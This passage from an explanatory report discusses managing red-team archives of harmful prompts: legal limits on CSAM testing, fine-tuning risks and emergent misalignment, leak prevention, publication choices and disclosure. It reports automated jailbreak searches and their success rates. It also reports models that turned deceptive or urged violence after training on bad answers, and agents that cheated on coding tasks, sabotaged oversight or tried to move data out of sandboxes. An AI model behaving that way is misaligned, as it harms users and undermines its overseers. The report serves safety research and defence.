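US federal law also gives red teams little protection. One defense to a possession charge covers people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A search with 100 cells could pass that limit within minutes. Deleting the files without legal advice is also risky, because online services that report such material generally have to preserve it for a year.

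In a New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argues that current law scares companies away from testing whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material, because it does not adequately protect well-meaning testers from legal risk. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Stanford proposal for a safe harbor that would let companies test without fear of prosecution. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexualized images from the chatbot Grok, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on the idea, according to Stanford HAI.

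Congress does not appear to have passed such a law. A narrower bill, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, passed the Senate in May 2026. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, the bill would protect approved cloud companies that store this material for law enforcement agencies. It would not cover a company that generates the material while testing its own model.

The UK has gone further, but its protection for testers is incomplete. The UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that AI-generated CSAM is already illegal to make, possess or distribute there. In November 2025, the Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that existing law either blocked companies from testing for such material or exposed them to significant legal risk. The memorandum also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made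 without consent.

The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and its section on testing took effect on June 29. That section gives testers no defense until the government creates one through regulations, which Parliament must approve, and the defense can cover only testers the government has authorized. The government can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees for it and withdraw it, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. No such regulations seem to have appeared yet, so a UK red team should not assume that it may generate this material.

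It is also unclear how long an authorized tester could keep the results. An earlier draft expressly mentioned "the retention of information" in connection with testing. The final text covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing. That wording could cover short-term storage but doesn't clearly allow a permanent archive. The conditions will probably settle this. The government also plans an expert group to prevent leaks and support the researchers doing the tests, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

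Text can be illegal as well. UK law already bans possession of advice on sexually abusing children, and the Act will extend the ban to advice on creating abuse images. The Act will also criminalize making or possessing a "thing" made for creating such images, and it defines "thing" to include electronic information. Read literally, that definition could cover a prompt that a search evolved to make an image model produce abuse images. According to the government's factsheet, the offense targets offenders who optimize models for this purpose and won't criminalize AI developers, but a court would apply the words of the Act. Neither provision had come into force by late August 2026.

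A red team without legal protection should therefore exclude this category before the search starts, and also block it in the image model and the storage system. If any such material gets through, the team should stop the run and restrict access without making further copies. Nobody should open the files to check the judge's verdict or send them to a colleague for a second opinion. The company's lawyers can then decide whether the company has to report, preserve or destroy the files.

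## Is it safe to train models on harmful archive members?

The best reason to keep a harmful prompt is that it can help make a model safer. A red team pairs the prompt with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on many such pairs. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small, specialized dataset. But the logs also contain the harmful answers the prompts produced, and training on those can make a model worse, sometimes in ways unrelated to the prompts.

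In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues tested the defensive use on Llama 2-chat 7B. They evolved 15 archives of prompts against it and set aside three, containing 300 prompts, for testing. A larger Llama model, instructed to answer safely, wrote refusals to the other 1,200 prompts. The team then fine-tuned the 7B model on these refusals. Before fine-tuning, 92 percent of the test prompts drew unsafe answers according to GPT-4, and 95 percent according to Llama Guard. Afterward, the rates were 0.3 and 0.7 percent, or about one and two prompts.

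The side effects were small. Scores on a math test and a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, and a helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. The team attributed the drop in helpfulness to training only on attacks and expected that mixing in ordinary requests would prevent it.

The researchers then ran Rainbow Teaming again on the repaired model, and 39 percent of the prompts in the new archive worked. This was a harder test than the held-out prompts, which came from the same kind of search against the same unrepaired model as the training prompts and so probably resembled them. The new search kept whatever worked on the repaired model, as a determined attacker would. Even 39 percent may understate the remaining weakness, because the new search used the same risk categories and attack styles that the training had covered.

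### Attacks from outside the grid

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) extended the test to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer but much smaller model. They fine-tuned it to answer prompts from Rainbow Teaming and two publicly available safety datasets with a standard refusal, then attacked it with several methods. GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet train an attacker model to write harmful and varied prompts.

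| Attack method | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 1.8% |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 64% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 83% |

A lab that tested only with Rainbow Teaming would have concluded that the model was nearly safe. The attacker models were apparently not retrained against the repaired model, so an attacker that adapted to it might have succeeded more often. Fine-tuning on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts instead cut the success rates of all three attack methods to below 1 percent.

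Gaps in the archive may explain part of the difference. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found that Rainbow Teaming filled 40 to 66 percent of a grid of 154 niches, depending on the target model, while the paper's own method filled 96 to 98 percent. The paper suggests using such archives to strengthen models, but its main experiments measure attacks, not defenses. Training on other prompt collections also helps less against unfamiliar attacks. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that attack success on a test set from another source fell by 25.2 percent after Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on 2,000 generated prompts.

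Samvelyan and colleagues expected several rounds of attack and repair to work better than one. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Active Attacks*, using GFlowNet attackers on four small models, including Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. After each round, they fine-tuned the target on the prompts found so far and started a new attacker, which had to look for new weaknesses. The original models resisted 39.6 percent of attacks on average, compared with 91.0 percent after fine-tuning on ordinary GFlowNet prompts and 99.7 percent after repeated rounds.

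The 99.7 percent is more comparable to Rainbow Teaming's 0.3 percent than to its 39 percent, because the test attacks came from attackers trained before the final repair. A model that refuses every request would score 100 percent. Yun and colleagues found almost no change in ability on six standard tests, but such tests contain few harmless requests that look dangerous.

Their most useful result for archives is that training on prompts collected against a model with 1.5 billion parameters also made nine other models, including one with 70 billion, resist more than 97 percent of attacks. A lab could therefore build its training archive against a small, cheap model and use it to protect a large one.

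### Which part the model learns to write

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model to make a given answer more likely. If x is the prompt and y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>, … are the successive pieces of the answer, the training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the training software leaves the prompt out of the loss, the model learns how to respond to the prompt but not how to write it. If the loss includes the prompt, the model also learns to write it. The same archive can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on which response the lab uses as y.

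| What the model sees | What it learns to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | A refusal | A safer model |
| Harmful prompt | The harmful answer | A model that gives such answers |
| Harmful prompt and its answer | The label "unsafe" | A judge |
| A risk category and attack style | The harmful prompt | An attacker |

Harmful answers are legitimate training data for judges. An attacker model needs the same restrictions as the archive, because anyone who has the model can generate more prompts like those in the archive.

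Even the first row can go wrong, because the archive holds the prompts that were best at preventing refusals. Yun and colleagues added an instruction to refuse and had each target model write its own refusals. If a model still answers 5 percent of 1,200 prompts, the training set contains 60 harmful answers, and a judge that misses 10 percent of them leaves six. The fixed refusal that Kwon and colleagues used avoids this risk, but it may teach the model to refuse bluntly when a more helpful answer would be safe.

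### When harmful answers change everything else

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly much more widely.

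Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with other subjects, including health, law, car repair and math. They generated 6,000 questions per subject and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment on 44 test questions, while the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, so a quick look at the training data may miss the most harmful answers.

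Other groups have found large effects in newer open models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

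The most relevant comparison for archives comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, in which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets of bad answers. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They scored how much worse each model became as a fraction of how much worse it could have become. For example, a model that deceived in 50 percent of cases before training and 75 percent afterward would score 0.5. A negative score means the model improved. The table gives the average scores for four kinds of behavior.

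| Behavior | After bad answers | After good answers to the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| False statements | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Almost all of the damage came from the answers rather than the prompts. This supports training on archived prompts paired with refusals, though the prompts in these datasets were mostly ordinary questions, not evolved attacks.

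Susceptibility varied widely between models, with no clear relation to size. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, Ministral 3 14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.001. The low score may not mean that Qwen3.8 is immune, because the fine-tuning method changed less of its unusual architecture.

### How much of this applies to an archive?

Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a model on the harmful answers from a quality-diversity archive and then tested it for emergent misalignment. Most of the experiments above paired innocent questions with harmful answers, whereas a red-teaming log pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. Training on those answers is likely to make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, which Domingues and colleagues treat as a related but separate failure from emergent misalignment. It could also cause broader misalignment.

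Archives of programs are closer to the original experiment because each member is itself an answer. A lab that fine-tunes its program-writing model on an archive's elites teaches it to write programs like them. The drone company's elites would include controllers with a minimum obstacle distance of zero, which are much like the insecure code that Betley's team used. The company could include these controllers in the training set without intending any harm, only because they delivered the most parcels.

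Records of cheating agents, such as agent 114, carry a different risk. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more deception and more sabotage of oversight in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, though they found no broad misalignment.

Bad data is less dangerous when it makes up a small share of the training set. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect depended on the proportion of incorrect answers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models trained on bad advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent. Dilution makes the accidental inclusion of bad data less serious, but one model in six is too many for a lab to rely on dilution.

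### Archives that leak into training data

A lab can also train on an archive without knowing it. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a published archive may end up in the training data for the next generation of models. During pretraining, the early stage of training that uses this text, a model learns to predict all of it. The text usually isn't separated into prompts and answers, so the model learns to write both.

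One archive would be a tiny part of the trillions of words in a pretraining dataset, so it would probably have little effect on a model's general behavior. The risk is greater for a small fine-tuning dataset built from public files, where a few thousand harmful answers could be a large share of the data. A leak also spoils the archive as a test, because a model that has already seen the prompts with refusals can get a good score just by remembering them.

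The usual precaution is for the publisher to put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The string can also help detect leaks afterward, since a model that completes it correctly was almost certainly trained on it.

Canary strings have several weaknesses:

- They work only if developers choose to look for them.
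- Someone who copies ten prompts into a blog post will probably leave the string behind, and so may software that splits long files into pieces.
- A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the file.
- Anyone looking for harmful material can search for the string too.

The string should be in each archive member's record but outside the prompt, because a mutation could alter a string inside the prompt and the extra text could change how the target model responds. A lab could also use a different string for each release, so that a string in a model's output would show which release leaked.

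Developers can also filter by content, which doesn't require the publisher's cooperation. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological weapons. The models still had little knowledge of the subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens (word pieces) of such text, and filtering did not reduce their other abilities. But they could still use the dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering would do little to stop someone who already has a copy of the archive.

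That experiment was about knowledge, but most prompt archives contain techniques for getting around refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which is more relevant to behavior, compares a model pretrained on unfiltered text with one pretrained without writing about misaligned AI, and with others trained on extra text about misaligned or well-behaved AI. It concludes that pretraining text about AI affects how models later behave. Logs of misbehaving agents might have a similar effect, but the study did not test them or attack prompts. A content filter would also have to distinguish an archive from a safety paper that quotes it, and it would sometimes mistake one for the other.

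### Rules for training on an archive

The following rules are proposals based on these results, except where a named group already follows them.

A lab should store prompts and harmful answers separately. The people who fine-tune a model then receive only prompts and checked refusals, so a script that reads the wrong column can't train the model on harmful answers. The people who train judges need the harmful answers and should get them under stricter conditions.

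Testing requires whole archives that no model has trained on. Samvelyan and colleagues set aside three complete archives, which is better than setting aside every fifth prompt, because prompts from the same search may share ancestors. At least one test archive should come from a different attack method, because Stable-GFlowNet did well against the model that had trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts. The lab should also use this archive sparingly, since repeatedly choosing between model versions by their scores on it gradually turns it into training data.

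For every training run, the lab should record the hashes of the members it used, the answers paired with them, and the resulting model. If someone later finds harmful answers in a batch, the lab can look up which models to retest. The record should cover judges and attacker models too, because they may still reflect a member after the lab has destroyed it.

Each newly trained model then needs several tests, and the lab should run the same ones on the version from before the training.

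| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Held-out archives | The model did not learn to refuse |
| A new search against the repaired model | It refuses only familiar attacks |
| Attacks from another method | The archive left gaps |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | It refuses too much |
| Questions on unrelated subjects | Emergent misalignment |

The last test has to cover a broad range of questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies from question to question, so a short list can miss it. Domingues and colleagues' models scored zero on the eight questions that researchers most often use after training on insecure code, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. The test is worth running even if the training data looks harmless, because Shao and colleagues' models became less safe after training on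 data they had generated themselves.

If a model fails the last test, the lab should go back to the version from before the training and remove the bad data. A quicker repair is to train the model further on good examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI needed only 200 to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Domingues and colleagues cite later work in which some repairs only hid the problem, so the models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained certain cues.

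## Who may see an archive, and what should be published?

A lab that publishes part of an archive can release more later, but it can't take anything back once other people have copied it. The table lists seven options for publication, roughly from most to least open.

| Option | What outsiders can check | What a misuser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full archive | Whether each member does what the lab reports | Tested members, sorted by kind |
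| Code only | Whether another run gives similar results | The means to make a new archive, at the cost of running the search |
| Disarmed or placeholder members | How the members work, apart from the missing part | A template to complete |
| Aggregate maps | Whether the reported totals make sense | Hints about where to search |
| Access on application | The same as with a full archive, but only for approved people | Nothing, unless an approved person leaks it or a false application succeeds |
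| Private disclosure | The affected developer can confirm the flaw | Nothing, unless the developer leaks it |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though others can run a similar search |

The order is only rough, because code that takes little compute to run can be more useful to someone who intends harm than an old archive whose prompts no longer work.

Leaving out the harmful members may not be enough if the release includes the lineage. Suppose the drone company publishes its records without controller D, which flies fast just above the street. If the records still include D's parent, C, and the mutation that turned C into D, anyone can rebuild D by changing two settings. The records of D's descendants can reveal the same information. D's child G inherited a minimum obstacle distance of zero, and the record of G's child, controller I, shows a mutation that raised the distance from zero to 4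 meters. Reversing that mutation recovers G. The company can safely publish controller I, but not the record of the mutation that produced it.

### What six projects released

Research teams have made quite different choices about what to publish. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) extended Rainbow Teaming in *RainbowPlus* so that each cell keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, and they released the code. Against Ministral 8B, their search collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for the original method. The table compares their release with five others. One of these, FailureScope, groups known failures instead of running a quality-diversity search, but its release includes attack data.

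| Project | What the team released | Limits and safeguards | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues) | A detailed description in 2024, and an archive download by June 2026 | No code, datasets or mutation prompts in 2024 | Possible misuse and legal concerns |
| RainbowPlus (Dang and colleagues) | Code | Guidelines for ethical use | Shared progress on safety |
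| Manifold of Failure (Munshi and colleagues) | Maps, framework, metrics and a simulation | No prompts | Use by other researchers |
| Structured attacks (Mitra) | Code and archive files | A generic placeholder, usage guidelines and rate limits | Safer models and reproducible results |
| FailureScope (Saban) | Code, test tasks and 630 records of attacks on agents | A statement of intended use | Finding failures helps people fix them |
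| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | Code and logs, with a promise of the full lineage | No access keys or parts that grant elevated access | Benefits that outweigh the risks |

In their 2024 conference paper, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that any collection of jailbreak prompts carries "a small but non-negligible misuse potential." They held back their code and data "for now" while they assessed the risks, but published pseudocode, settings and the instructions for their judge. They thought a group with enough resources could reproduce the work. By June 2026, their project website had a link to download an archive, with no explanation for the change. Waiting to publish makes sense for prompts, since most of them lose value as developers replace their models.

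Samvelyan and colleagues' earlier caution probably had less effect than they hoped, because others soon built similar tools. They thought that the amount of computing their method needed and its lack of a specific target would discourage misuse. A year later, RainbowPlus greatly reduced both obstacles. When Dang and colleagues tested it on 400 specific harmful requests, runs took about an hour and a half on average and used a single graphics card. The search obtained unsafe answers to 79 percent of the requests from Llama 2 7B, but only 6 percent from GPT-4.1 Nano. A lab that withholds its code should therefore expect to delay similar tools rather than prevent them, and should plan how to use the extra time.

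Some of the safeguards in the table are only requests. Saban asks people not to use the FailureScope data to train language models or build attacks on deployed systems, but the data's Creative Commons license allows any use with credit. Anyone who downloads Mitra's code can remove its rate limits. Replacing the harmful request with a placeholder is a stronger safeguard, because an attacker has to supply the missing part and test whether the attack still works.

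The reasons given for publishing a release don't always cover everything in it. Saban acknowledges that people could misuse generated test tasks, but considers the risk acceptable because the tasks cover mathematics, general knowledge and code. That description fits the 1,203 generated tasks, but not the 630 records of attacks that tried to make agents send data out of a sandbox. Publishing those records may still be reasonable, but it needs a separate argument.

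The Darwin Gödel Machine has the most complete release. In their code repository, Zhang and colleagues link to all the language model output from the paper's experiments. They also warn users that the agents' code could behave destructively, though they think malicious behavior is highly unlikely. This release is easier to justify than a collection of attacks, because most of the agents were only working to improve their programming. The logs still needed cleaning, since an ordinary program can print a password or access key by accident.

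None of the six teams appears to report warning the developers of affected models before publishing. This hardly matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which didn't collect attacks. Most of the Rainbow Teaming researchers worked at Meta, which makes the Llama models they mainly attacked, but their prompts also worked on other companies' models. Dang and colleagues urge red teams to work with developers to fix weaknesses but don't report doing so. Mitra identifies the types of attack that worked best against each named model but doesn't mention contacting the companies.

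### The case for openness

Replication is the most familiar reason to publish an archive, but open data also lets outsiders find mistakes the original team missed. In *Manifold of Failure*, for example, Munshi and colleagues report that an attack method called GCG filled 7.2 percent of the grid's 625 cells on Llama-3-8B, which is 45 cells. The same table lists 173 harmful cells for GCG. Under the paper's definition, a harmful cell must be filled, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Readers can detect the error from the totals, but they need the underlying results to tell which number to correct.

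Readers can also use open code to settle smaller questions. In the main description of Mitra's method, the judge gives scores of 0, 0.4 or 1, yet the best attacks on two models scored 0.8. The appendix lists 0.8 as a fourth possible score but doesn't explain when the judge gives it, so readers can look for the rule in the published code. The archive files may be less useful for checking coverage, since the appendix describes them as holding the top ten attacks for each model, while the search filled 36 cells.

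Withholding code makes fair comparisons harder. Samvelyan and colleagues reported that Rainbow Teaming had attack success rates above 90 percent on every model they tested. When Dang and colleagues ran it on four newer models, its success rates were between 3 and 64 percent. The newer models may have been harder to attack, but Dang and colleagues also used a different judge, fewer iterations and, apparently, a much smaller model to rewrite the prompts. Nobody outside the original team can run the original version to find out how much each difference mattered.

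Full data can also support a surprising claim. Saban's attack records include both the judge's verdicts and the sandbox's results, so other researchers can check how often the two disagreed.

A few trusted reviewers could do this checking without a public release, and they would probably catch arithmetic errors. This works less well for disputed claims, because a lab that picks its own reviewers may avoid its strongest critics.

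Smaller developers also benefit from open archives. A company without a red team could train its own model to refuse the published prompts, since prompts collected against one model can help protect others. But it could also get those prompts by applying for access. The case for open archives is strongest for developers who would never apply, such as volunteers who adapt open models in their spare time.

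### The case for restriction

The case for restricting an archive depends mainly on who could be harmed before anyone can fix the problem. Prompts that work on one model often work on others, so a published archive can be used to attack products that the lab never tested. The developer of a hosted model may need weeks to fix it, and nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded or make a toxic molecule harmless.

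Supporters of openness can argue convincingly that publishing a few hundred more familiar attacks on old models would help attackers little, since attackers already exchange jailbreak prompts. The argument is weaker for a quality-diversity archive, because the search is designed to find kinds of attack that nobody has collected yet and to sort them by kind.

A second reply is that attackers can run the search themselves. RainbowPlus shows that they can for many prompt searches. This suggests that a lab should think harder about releasing its code than about releasing any single prompt. With molecules, releasing the code can be far more dangerous than releasing the results, as with the program that Urbina and Ekins redirected to search for toxic molecules.

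Even aggregate maps can help an attacker somewhat. On GPT-OSS-20B, random prompting found harmful answers in only 3 cells of Munshi and colleagues' grid, while MAP-Elites found them in 146. Someone who knows where those cells are can skip much of the search, although they still have to write prompts that work. A lab can make the map less useful to attackers by publishing a coarser version, such as one with 25 large cells instead of 625 small ones. Other researchers would learn less about the exact pattern of failures, but they could still compare models.

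On balance, the right option depends more on the kind of member than on any general view of openness:

- For prompts that work only on models nobody uses anymore, a full release is usually reasonable.
- For prompts that work on current models, the lab should tell the developers first and publish later.
- For programs that exploit a security flaw, a disarmed version is enough for most research, as with the collections of disarmed malware.
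- For toxic molecules and dangerous genetic sequences, the lab should share details only with approved applicants, if at all.

### Sharing with approved applicants

The best precedent for access on application comes from biosecurity. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check whether an order could produce something dangerous. In a 2025 paper in Science, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues reported that AI protein-design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that some of this software no longer recognized them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on better screening.

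The team's data and code could have helped someone get past the screening, but other researchers needed them to check the results. The team therefore gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organization that now manages access. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers apply for what they need, IBBIS reviews who they are and what they plan to do, and approved users sign an agreement before they receive anything. IBBIS can relax the restrictions if the risk falls, and can hand everything to another organization if it can no longer look after the material.

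This was not a quality-diversity search, but the material was similar to an archive in that it contained many variants of known hazards. A lab could divide its own archive into tiers in much the same way:

| Tier | Material | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of members, success rates and coarse maps | Everyone |
| 2 | Harmless members and a lineage without the harmful parts | Everyone, or registered users |
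| 3 | Harmful members | Approved applicants with a specific purpose |
| 4 | Code and scoring rules that can quickly produce more harmful members | Very few people, under stricter agreements |

This scheme is a proposal. The last tier would be unnecessary for a search whose code is already public, and the first two tiers would be enough for most robot searches.

An independent gatekeeper like IBBIS costs money, but it keeps labs from choosing their own critics. It can also keep the material available after a research team breaks up. A lab that handles applications itself should at least publish its criteria and the number of requests it refuses.

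A simpler arrangement is to have people request access through a form. Google's *Adversarial Nibbler* is a collection of prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. The data has an open license, but anyone who wants all the images from a round, or the test set that the organizers withheld, has to fill out a form explaining why. A form like this discourages casual misuse and records who asked, but it offers little protection against someone willing to lie unless somebody checks the answers.

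A team can restrict access to its archive and still publish its paper. Under the NeurIPS checklist that Samvelyan and colleagues completed, reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to its contribution. The checklist also suggests usage rules or restricted access for releases with a high risk of misuse. A conference could also ask teams submitting attack papers whether they had told the affected developers.

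### Telling developers first

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the company that can fix it, then publishes the details after an agreed repair period, often 90 days. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Without a deadline, the company could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI needs a similar system and made three main proposals. Researchers should use standard reports and follow agreed rules when testing models. Developers should run programs that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Someone should coordinate reports that concern several developers. The third proposal is especially relevant to archives of prompts that transfer between companies' models.

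An archive is harder to report than a single software flaw because one search can produce thousands of successful prompts, and no developer wants thousands of separate reports. The red team could instead send one report for each group of related prompts, giving the model version, the number of attempts and successes, the judge's estimated error rate and a few examples. The developer could request the rest through a secure channel. The red team should also hold back some prompts to test the repair.

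How much a delay helps depends on how soon somebody else will find the same weakness. Suppose other people find it independently and at random, at an average rate of λ times a day. The chance that nobody does so during a delay of T days is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

If others find such a weakness about once a year, it has a 78 percent chance of staying secret through a 90-day delay. If they find it about once a month, the chance is only 5 percent. The red team should therefore ask for a quick repair rather than a long delay when prompts are easy to find. It should publish early if attackers are already using the weakness, since users may need the warning.

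Private disclosure works poorly for models that people can download, since existing copies stay vulnerable. The red team could also warn companies that run the model for others, because they can add filters. After that, delaying publication further mostly protects people who can't or won't update, and the team has to weigh their safety against everyone else's interest in the results.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

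A lab may want to prove that it has a finding before it can safely publish the details. It can do this with a hash commitment:

$$c = H(r, x)$$

Here x is the file that describes the finding, r is a long random value and H is a hash function. The lab publishes c immediately and keeps r and x secret. As in the search log, the random value stops outsiders from finding x by hashing likely guesses. Once disclosure is safe, the lab publishes r and x, and anyone can recompute the hash. If the lab had changed the file, the result would not match c.

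Anthropic used this method in April 2026 for software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Many had no fix yet, so the company published hashes of the details and promised to reveal the details once the flaws were fixed. Until then, outsiders knew that the files existed but had to trust the company about what they contained.

A commitment proves that the lab had a certain file by a certain date, but not that the flaw is real or serious. A lab could also commit to 100 doubtful findings and later reveal only the ten that turned out correct. To prevent this, it should number its commitments and account for every one by a fixed date, including those for findings that turned out wrong.

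A single hash can cover a whole archive if the lab builds a Merkle tree. The lab hashes each member with its own random value, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. To prove that a certain prompt was among 10,000 members without revealing the other prompts, the lab discloses that prompt, its random value and 14 other hashes.

An auditor could use the same structure to check a lab's claims without receiving the full archive. The lab would publish the final hash first. The auditor would then choose 100 members at random, and the lab would have to reveal exactly those. If 90 of them worked, the success rate for the whole archive would probably be between 83 and 94 percent. Under this proposal, the lab could still leave embarrassing members out of the archive before computing the hash, so the auditor would also need the sandbox's count of candidates to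 look for missing ones.

### Access inside the lab

Restricting outsiders' access achieves little if every employee can copy the archive. The release and ethics statements by Samvelyan and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, Mitra, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe who on the team can open the archive's harmful entries. The closest practice that a large lab reports covers model weights. In 2025, Anthropic announced that access to its weights required authorization from two people. That shows a large company can work under such a rule, but not that Anthropic applies it to red-team data.

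Four rules from ordinary information security would suit an archive:

- A named custodian decides who gets access, and a deputy takes over during absences. Without a deputy, people are likely to start sharing passwords.
- Two people approve the riskiest actions, such as exporting members, opening the most dangerous categories or publishing anything. Requiring two approvals for every prompt would slow the red team too much.
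- The system records who opened or copied each member, in a log that the custodian can't edit. If someone who normally opens 20 members a day suddenly opens 3,000, another person should ask why.
- Access expires after a set period, perhaps 30 days, unless the user explains why they still need it. Otherwise the list of people with access will keep growing as employees change jobs.

A three-person university group can't fully separate these roles. It could ask a colleague outside the project to act as the second approver and keep a copy of the log. The second approver matters most when the group wants to publish, because researchers benefit from releasing a striking result and may underestimate its risks.

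Many people who want to use an archive don't need to see what is in it. A developer who wants to know whether a new model resists the prompts could submit it to an internal testing service and receive only the success rate for each category. The lab could also offer this service to smaller companies that let the lab run their models on its own computers. If the lab sent the prompts to a company's servers instead, the company could record them and would soon have most of the archive.
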